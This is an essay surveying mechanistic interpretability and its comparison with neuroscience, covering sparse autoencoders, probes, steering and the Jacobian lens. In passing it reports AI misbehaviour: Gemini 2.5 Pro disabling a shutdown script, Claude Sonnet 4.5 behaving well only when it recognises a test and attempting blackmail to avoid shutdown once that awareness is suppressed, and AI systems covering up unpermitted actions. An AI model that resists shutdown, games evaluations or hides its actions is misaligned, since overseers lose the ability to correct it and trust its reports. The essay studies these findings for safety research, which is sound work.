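Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, small networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face may use either an algorithm nicknamed the Clock or one nicknamed the Pizza, depending on their width and how much they rely on attention. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) found similar variety across thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. Features therefore seem more likely to carry over to a new model than the circuits that use them, and researchers will probably have to work out many circuits again each time.

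### Keeping full understanding as the goal

In late 2025 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. Some others in the field had turned to less ambitious methods that promised quicker results. Gao thinks full understanding would help most when several explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well, for example when a model might be cooperating sincerely or only pretending to. He compares it to using a proper debugger after years of adding print statements to a program, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also expects that future AI systems will look very different from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

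Gao believes the field can measure its progress towards this goal. Researchers can test a description of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with ones predicted from the description, then checking whether the model performs as well as before. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, but he takes this as a sign of plenty of room to improve.

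Gao's main example of progress starts in 2022, when researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP blocks. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, Gao's team now finds circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a person can often understand in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models with sparse connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. He hopes that researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from making an interpretable GPT-1.

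Gao grants that full understanding might be impossible. One reader of his essay thought it was impossible, because no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in their head. The reader also argued that answering even one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the system. This is a strong objection to Gao's goal, but neuroscientists haven't reached that goal for any animal either, so Transformer research could match neuroscience without reaching it.

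### Training models to be easier to read

Gao's sparse models are tidier versions of the system he studies, something neuroscientists can't produce for brains. The idea is older than his essay. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, from 2021, starts with how much neuroscientists learned from crude tools. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding to the rat, and ten years later Robert Heath showed something similar in people. They couldn't copy a brain, pause it or run it again, and their electrodes were much larger than the circuits they were studying. Brains didn't evolve to be readable, so people who deliberately aim for readable networks should be able to do better. However, these examples don't fully support the 2021 essay's optimism, because finding a region that produces reward falls far short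 of explaining how the region works.

Bali and colleagues found that an ordinary training choice made attention heads much more consistent between runs. They used a form of weight decay, which discourages large weights. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a more ambitious plan to control what a model learns from each example. The company's researchers use a sparse autoencoder to split a training update into features so that they can choose which ones the model learns. In one example, the training text solves maths problems in pirate-speak, and the researchers want the model to learn only the maths. Removing the pirate features from the update doesn't work, because the model learns to represent them another way. The company has algorithms that avoid this problem, but so far they handle only fairly simple behaviours. The plan also requires researchers to already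 understand a good deal about the model.

### Does better access lead to understanding?

Better access removes the obstacle of measurement, but it will lead to understanding only if measurement was the main obstacle. The history of neuroscience contains evidence for and against this.

The fly's sense of heading supports the optimists' view, because researchers confirmed the theory of how it works within two years of first seeing the bump of activity in a living fly. Researchers described and tested the induction head in Transformers in a year or two, while a good account of a mechanism in an animal has typically taken one or two decades.

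V1 is a better case for the sceptics. Poor sampling was only part of the reason for Olshausen and Field's low estimate. Even with perfect recordings of every neuron, the models of the time would have explained at most 30 to 40% of the responses, and probably less, since the neurons that experimenters miss also seem harder to predict. More data helped later researchers build better models, but the best ones are networks that are hard to interpret.

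Very small networks provide a cleaner test. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some of them read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. ARC wants an explanation that lets someone calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could measure it by testing random examples with the same computing power. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. It more or less succeeded with 32 parameters, but not with 432. In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do (one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest), but most of the others have too many connections to separate like this. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries*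 (August 2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

ARC's standard is much stricter than the usual one in neuroscience. We count the crab's pyloric rhythm as explained, although nobody can calculate from one crab's conductances how reliably its rhythm will run. By that looser standard, ARC has part of a mechanism for its 432-parameter network. But this network is recurrent and far smaller than any useful Transformer, and ARC's researchers failed to explain it fully even though they could see every number in it.

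### Structure that brains have and Transformers may lack

Some people who have studied brains think they are easier to understand than Transformers in one important respect, because brains have distinct parts in predictable places. The substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain, has much the same function and location in different people and even in different species. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that brains might be organised like this because keeping a computation in one place saves energy, and because sparse connections encourage individual neurons to represent something specific. Transformers have no comparable pressure to keep related computations together, since every layer can read whatever earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

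Evolution also favoured brains that keep working after an injury, which may have helped to keep their functions separate. But robustness can instead make a system harder to understand. Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each step. If that share is 10%, at least three neurons must represent a concept for it to remain available 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³ = 0.999), so the concept can't depend on a single neuron that researchers could identify.

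It is less clear whether Transformers lack a fixed anatomy. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares training runs of a model with 14 million parameters. In every run, the model learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words in much the same way, but the layer that contained the most important heads varied. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models from different runs had strikingly similar large-scale structure. These results are compatible, because two models can share a general layout and still put a particular function in different layers. Bali and colleagues found that a head's best match in another model usually lies at a similar depth, with more scatter in the middle layers. Researchers studying a new model therefore know roughly where to look, though neuroscientists have a much better atlas of the brain. An atlas matters less for a Transformer, because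 researchers can test every head one by one.

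## The view that only partial understanding is within reach

Researchers can read every number in a network, but some now aren't convinced that people will ever understand a large one completely. They think that partial knowledge of large models is attainable and already useful, but that near-complete knowledge probably won't arrive in time to matter. They therefore argue that researchers should choose problems by how useful the answers would be. Neel Nanda, the best-known defender of this pragmatic view, started out with much higher hopes.

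### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that he had moved from idealistic ambition to "optimistic pragmatism". When he entered the field four or five years earlier, Olah's work on image networks made it seem plausible that people could find out what every neuron does and how they all fit together. One of his own early results encouraged him. He studied the weights of a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, and found that it treats the numbers as angles and combines them with identities such as

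cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Nobody had programmed this method into the network, which arrived at it through training alone.

Nanda still thinks it was right to find out how far such work could go. But he found language models full of complications, and he no longer sees a realistic way to understand enough of one to give the guarantees some people want. The difficulty is coverage, the share of a system's computation that has a tested explanation. To guarantee that a model isn't deceiving anyone, researchers would need to explain so much of it that the remainder couldn't contain the deception. With 95% coverage, the deception could be in the other 5%. Nanda doubts that any other method can provide this guarantee either, and compares it to promising that a particular person will never betray you.

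Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, later wrote that Nanda's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda agreed with the milder view that in five or ten years people might understand AI models about as well as they understand bacteria or the human body, with decent explanations of many things but no claim to a complete one. Neuroscience is close to that point today, so the mechanistic study of Transformers could catch up with it even if Nanda is right that understanding will remain partial.

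Nanda also gave examples of partial understanding that was worth having. In one, a team led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim looked for chess problems that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't. They extracted a concept that AlphaZero used and built a course of problems around it, and the grandmasters learned it. Nanda knows of no other case in which people have learned a superhuman concept from a network's internals, and he thinks chess was easier than most subjects would be.

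### Why the DeepMind team gave up on complete understanding

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Several of their reasons concern the networks themselves. Superposition is harder to undo when a feature is spread over several layers, because no single layer contains all of it. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts can partly compensate, which makes the ablated part look less important than it is. Sparse autoencoders had been the main hope for dealing with superposition, but they still lose some of what a model computes, and the team saw no sign that this error would disappear.

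People now use models as agents, which makes full understanding harder. A circuit such as the induction head explains how a model predicts one token, but an agent may write thousands, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. The choice of each token is partly random, and the agent also calls outside tools whose results change what it does later. An explanation of a single prediction therefore covers very little of what the agent did.

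Gao's proposal to train models that are easier to interpret would avoid some of these problems. The Google DeepMind team acknowledged some progress on this but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

These reports describe difficulties but don't prove that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. The team regards it as one bet among several, and says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time and investment. The reports deserve weight because they come from people who had tried hard to make the ambitious approach work. But they had been trying for only a few years, while Hodgkin and Huxley took 13 years to explain a single kind of electrical impulse.

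### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation into a readable list of features. They judged each new design by how well it preserved the model's performance for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but they couldn't say how much an improvement mattered or how small the error needed to be.

The team then tried the tool on practical tasks, and in 2025 Kramár and other members published the results as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. One task was to detect harmful requests when the user had added a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals). The researchers looked in the model's activations for signs of a harmful request, such as one for hate speech or help with cybercrime. They tested each method on new jailbreaks, because a detector that catches only familiar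 ones is almost useless.

The simple method was a probe, which in its usual form calculates

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h holds the model's activations at one point, and p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples already labelled as harmful or harmless. The competing method was a similar classifier limited to a small number of sparse autoencoder features. The team expected this second classifier to work better on new jailbreaks because people could interpret the features it relied on, but it mostly did not.

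Wiblin put the success rate of the simple probes at 99.9%. Nanda called this technically true but warned that it would impress people more than it should. The probes detect harmful requests, which is different from detecting harmful intent in the model. Attackers have also had little chance to practise against them. Still, the experiment showed that even when a jailbroken model complied with a harmful request, its earlier activations marked the request as harmful. The jailbreak must therefore have disrupted a later step that normally leads from this information to a refusal.

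Sparse autoencoders also gave poor results on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They did better when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. In an experiment led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked several teams to find it. Most of the teams succeeded, and the winning team had a sparse autoencoder. The DeepMind researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders are a good tool for discovery but don't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

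This is only indirect evidence on whether people can understand Transformers. A probe has an advantage when researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. But if sparse autoencoders had recovered the units the model uses, a classifier built from those units should have handled new jailbreaks at least as well as the probe. It did worse, which is a reason to doubt sparse autoencoders in particular.

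A newer comparison suggests that researchers may not need a trained tool for some of this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's own neurons, chosen by what makes each one fire and what it adds to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with them worked about as well as using trained methods. For a pragmatist, this is a working tool that needs no training. It also supports the ambitious side a little, because it suggests that a network's existing parts may be more useful than researchers had assumed.

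### Steering Claude with one pair of prompts

The DeepMind team's main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and unexpectedly measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, so the tests could no longer show how it would behave elsewhere.

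A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic dealt with part of the problem by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. In the simplest version, researchers record the activations for two prompts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test. They then calculate

v = h(test) − h(no test)

and replace h with h − αv during the real evaluation, where α sets the strength of the change. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda put this first among the cases that had influenced him.

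The 8% figure is uncertain. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, so the true rate could be higher. Subtracting a vector can also have side effects, and the Google DeepMind team itself says a core difficulty in such work is showing that a change in behaviour isn't one of them.

The case is good evidence that researchers can influence a model without understanding it very well, much as Olds and Milner could influence a rat with an electrode. People who want a practical result may therefore not need to wait for a full explanation, though the case is little help in judging whether one is possible.

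### Proxy tasks and the simplest tool first

The DeepMind team now begins many projects with a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) safe. Since it can't experiment on future models, it looks for a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a model that already shows it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

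A proxy task can mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", but miss more careful deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful ones. Miller and Selverston's tests of the pyloric rhythm used the same logic. So a pragmatic project can still produce a tested mechanism, although it doesn't have to.

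Once they have a task, the researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer), steering or training a probe. They move on to more complicated ones only if these fail. They used this approach when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, appeared to resist being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that requesting the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

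The model's chain of thought suggested that this behavior came from confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, rather than from an instinct for self-preservation. The researchers tested this by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied. They didn't look at its activations.

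### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. The team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, component by component. It now concentrates on research that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic research, including work that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

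One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also weakens the pragmatists' rule of trying the simplest tool first, because reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025 but may not be for a newer model.

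Lindsey also points to recent incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did, and the public needs an explanation it can follow. Anthropic also wants to predict how its training will affect the alignment of future models.

These reasons concern urgency, and they would be just as strong if somebody could prove that a complete explanation of a language model would arrive in 2045. They explain why a company would put its researchers on other problems, which presumably slows the older programme, but they are not evidence that the programme would have failed. The same is true of part of the DeepMind team's argument. The team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and it takes seriously the possibility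 that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years.

The evidence on feasibility comes from five technical obstacles: superposition, self-repair, the errors of sparse autoencoders, the complexity of agents and the cost of interpretable models. The complexity of agents may be the most serious obstacle to a complete explanation, because it grows as models become more capable, while better tools could reduce the others. It is less of an obstacle to matching neuroscience, because the best mechanistic explanations in that field also cover short, well-defined behaviours.

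Anthropic's newer tools show what the change of priorities may mean in practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. AI agents with this tool also did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The method is complex, so its success is evidence against the idea that simple tools always win. However, it describes what an activation represents, not how the network computed it. Researchers who relied on such tools might become very good at catching misbehaviour and still have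 few mechanisms to compare with those known in the crab or the fly.

### Choosing discoveries in advance

The main reply to the pragmatists came from a reader who commented on the DeepMind post, arguing that people can hardly ever say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. If they had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years, they might never have started. On this view, researchers who always ask about impact will tend to miss the deepest results.

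The history of neuroscience partly supports this reply. When Hubel and Wiesel began their recordings, it would have been hard to name a practical task that justified the effort. But Hubel and Wiesel, like Darwin, are cited because their work succeeded, and nobody cites the many curious people who spent years on questions that led nowhere. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

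The DeepMind team partly agrees with the objection. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should keep doing it, though team members disagree about how much. But it thinks interpretability researchers already lean too far towards whatever interests them most. It recommends limiting open exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the researchers have found anything real. They may continue without one, but the team says that should be a deliberate choice.

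Lindsey's team works less strictly, following its curiosity until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this and gives the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example. That work is also DeepMind's favourite case for pragmatism, although the researchers behind it don't fully follow DeepMind's method.

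## The view that understanding lies at another level

The pragmatists gave up on a complete part-by-part explanation because they doubted it would arrive in time. Other researchers think such an explanation is the wrong goal, for brains as much as for Transformers. They expect that someone who could trace every connection still wouldn't understand the system. They study instead how the system learned, what task it performs, or what patterns span thousands of its neurons.

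### A short recipe and a long result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make this argument clearly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. Researchers can read all of the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

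They then argue that understanding has so far required a compact description, because people can reason with one and adapt it to new problems. Tic-tac-toe has such a description, since a player who follows three rules can't be beaten in any of the 255,168 possible games. Go has no known equivalent. Good play depends on a long tail of rules, so however many a student learns from books, learning the rest would still improve the student's game a lot. A network that plays Go well has to reflect all these rules, and a system that handles many such domains should be even harder to summarise.

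A full description of a trained network is long because it has to include many facts about the world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts aren't innate and don't follow from any general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many such facts about each. Training puts facts like these into the weights, so most of the information in a working network comes from data that have no short summary. As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task. Researchers couldn't readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and people still couldn't understand the compressed networks.

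The recipe for a trained network does have a short description: the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and a pointer to the dataset. The same may be true of brains. Human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, so the rules by which a brain grows and learns may be compact even if the resulting brain is not. The two therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

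Temperature and pressure describe a gas well even though nobody can list the state of every atom in it, so a brain or a trained network might have a similar higher-level description. Lillicrap and Kording answer that atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They concede that somebody may yet find a useful intermediate description of a trained network, and they offer a good test for one: people should be able to use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. Cammarata and colleagues have since come close to this for one part of an image network, which they rewrote by hand.

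If knowing the recipe for a system counts as understanding it, people already understand Transformers better than brains, because engineers wrote the recipe for Transformers while neuroscientists are still looking for the brain's. But the recipe leaves open most questions about a particular model. For example, researchers found the induction head by looking inside trained models, not by reading the training code.

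### Starting from the top

In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems. Such systems have huge numbers of components with weak, nonlinear connections, and scientists usually study them from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution.

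Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary also leaves out the unusual cases, which account for much of a model's complexity and many of the risks.

They add that the field's record is poor. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did a single task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. The essay claims that a decade of such work has produced roughly nothing. That judgment was too harsh even in May 2025, and later that year Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed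 misbehaviour that the company's ordinary tests had missed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress that pattern. Researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 in much the same way. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that organisation matters more than individual components.

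The size argument sets too high a standard for an explanation. No account of the human body fits in short-term memory, but physiologists understand the heart well and look up the rest. The comparison with weather also fits poorly with Lillicrap and Kording's case. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, whereas neurons are not.

### Marr's three levels

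Many neuroscientists organise this debate using a scheme that David Marr, who studied vision, developed in the 1970s. Marr held that fully explaining an information-processing system requires describing what it computes, the procedure it follows, and the hardware it runs on. He thought that anyone trying to understand how birds fly should start with aerodynamics, not the material of feathers.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) works through the levels for a Transformer that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

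At the level of computation, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The model receives the incomplete triple (France, capital, ?) and has to return the attribute that correctly completes it.

One possible procedure raises the scores of words associated with France, which might include "Paris", "French" and "euro". It also raises the scores of words associated with capitals, such as "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo", and of words associated with France and capitals together. It then combines the scores and picks the highest-scoring word, which is "Paris" because it belongs to all three groups.

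Vilas and colleagues add a level of basic operations to link this procedure to the hardware. Here the operation is a memory lookup, where a key detects a pattern and releases the content stored with it. MLP neurons can do this with their reading and writing vectors.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply the same scheme to deception. The computational questions include what counts as a lie for an AI system and which inputs lead it to tell one. At the level of procedure, researchers would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. Only the hardware level concerns particular heads and neurons. They find that most interpretability research has concentrated on hardware and neglected what the model computes.

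Both papers draw on experience with brains. Neuroscientists had long known which brain areas take part in understanding speech, but Vilas and colleagues report that the field worked out what each area contributes only after proposing the steps the task requires. Large projects to map the brain's wiring disappointed some of their supporters because circuits rarely match functions one to one. Similarly, researchers traced factual recall in Transformers to certain MLP layers, but changing those layers didn't reliably edit the facts as they had expected.

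The parts are still worth studying. Both papers recommend working on all the levels together, because the hardware rules out some procedures, and researchers can use a proposed procedure to decide what to look for in the hardware. The fly's sense of heading fits this advice well, since theorists had proposed the ring long before anyone could record from it. The 2024 model of the fly's visual system also fits, because it combined a wiring map with a task.

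### The geometry of a population

One way to study procedures without going through neurons one at a time is population geometry. It treats the activity of N neurons as a point in a space with N dimensions and studies the shape that these points form. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives a simple example with 5,000 simulated neurons. The activity x always satisfies

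x = U y

where y is a list of only six numbers and U is a fixed matrix that spreads them over all the neurons. An analysis of the network's spontaneous activity can recover these six dimensions and how they change over time, which is a far shorter description than 5,000 separate recordings. The researchers had built the network so that this would work, and they didn't expect such models to reveal directly how real brains operate.

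Some real systems have a simple geometry, such as the fly's ring for heading and the clock face in Nanda's small network. A study published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025 found geometric structure behind a counting task in a language model. A geometric description may also stay useful longer than a list of neurons, since the features of two small Transformers can match after a rotation. Researchers still have to find out which parts of the network produce the geometry and which use it.

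### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues take up a programme close to the one Lillicrap and Kording recommended. They propose a mathematical theory of training, called learning mechanics, that would predict broad averages, as the physics of gases does. They consider it almost hopeless to follow every parameter of a large model.

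They see such a theory emerging from networks simple enough to solve exactly, from the behaviour of networks as their size approaches infinity, and from regularities that recur across very different models. One such regularity is that a model's error falls as a power law in its computing power, data and number of parameters, so engineers can already forecast how well a larger model will do. They can also choose the learning rate on a small model and, with the right scaling, reuse it on a large one.

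Another regularity concerns sharpness, the curvature of the error surface in its steepest direction. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by

1 − ηλ

If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there. The law predicts an exact value, 2/η, without any description of individual neurons.

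These results also complicate the claim that people understand the training recipe, since someone can know every line of the training code without knowing why it works. Simon and colleagues describe today's training methods as largely the product of trial and error, and no one can yet reliably predict the exponents of the power laws from theory.

Learning mechanics is meant to complement the study of a model's parts. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They hope their theory will show when common assumptions about features and circuits hold, but they accept that it can't answer questions about meaning by itself. For example, a formula for a model's average error isn't enough to determine whether the model is lying.

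### Reading concepts in the middle of a network

The most detailed evidence for a useful intermediate level comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words.

An older tool, the logit lens, does this by applying the unembedding matrix to the middle of the network as if it were the end. That works poorly in early layers, which represent things differently. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at layer l affects the last layer:

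J(l) = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average runs over tokens and over 1,000 prompts. A single prompt would mix up what a concept is with how the model happens to be using it, and averaging reduces this problem. The result is one matrix per layer, and the lens is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h))

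where norm is the usual rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers can use these directions to change what the model represents.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with the ant component, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps,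 the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

The model can use the same word in many different operations. Replacing France with China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less successful in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 gave the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101.

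The lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but they seem to matter a great deal for reasoning. In one test, the researchers split the representation of a hidden step into a small part that lies along lens directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions.

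The paper compares this to global workspace theory, the theory that information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when many specialised processes can share it. The comparison concerns what the representations do. A Transformer lacks the feedback loops thought to sustain such a workspace in the brain. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The experiments are strong because they change the model's internal state and then check specific predictions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, finds this evidence impressive but points out that the lens shows the variables in a computation, not the algorithm that produces them. For example, the lens shows "spider" between the question and the answer, but not how the model got from webs to spiders. In the reviewer's own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model,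 some prompts gave weaker evidence of two separate steps because swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the replication failed on that much smaller and older model. The original paper does not settle how the workspace depends on a model's size.

### Short parts of a long whole

The compression argument is probably right about large language models as a whole, since a complete description of a model that stores thousands of facts can't fit on a page. A dictionary can't be shortened to a page either, but anyone can explain in a few sentences how to look up a word. If a model retrieves most of its facts by one procedure, researchers could understand that procedure without listing the facts.

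Several parts do have short descriptions, including the induction head and Nanda's clock-face method. Chess, like Go, has no short guide to perfect play, yet researchers extracted a concept from AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters. Training can also make a network simpler. In grokking, a network appears to memorise its examples, then abruptly starts to handle new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's shortest description typically becomes shorter during this change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract.

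Nobody knows how much of a large model is like this. ARC's researchers couldn't separate most of the neurons in a network with 432 parameters, although its task takes one sentence to state. Still, a short description can omit much of the tail and be among the best by neuroscience's standards, since the small models of monkey V1 capture only about half of the explainable variance.

Losing unusual cases is a bigger problem for people who want to know what a model will do in rare situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott fault mechanistic explanations for this, but a higher-level summary normally leaves out even more, so their objection also applies to the top-down approach. Learning mechanics aims for accurate averages and doesn't try to give guarantees about the worst case.

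The Jacobian lens can help with some rare cases. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it did so in none of 180 runs. Researchers used the lens to find that the model suspected it was being tested. When they removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which showed that its suspicion was part of the reason for its good behaviour. However, the reviewer suspects that some of the effect came from stopping the model from writing such words.

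Other behaviour may not show up in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, so it must be keeping track of their length. Yet the lens shows almost no numbers meanwhile, and swapping the numbers' lens directions doesn't move the line break. If someone asks for the length, numbers appear in the lens and the same swap changes the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a harmful habit could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it often enough. Finding such a habit would probably require looking at the parts of the model that carry it out.

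## Are the parts of a Transformer legible?

Looking at a model's parts helps only if people can tell what each part does. By 2023, much of the field had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and had turned to sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, one of the people who had first made neurons look unreadable said he had misread the evidence. The debate since then has been about MLP neurons, and the new results barely cover attention heads.

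### How neurons came to look unreadable

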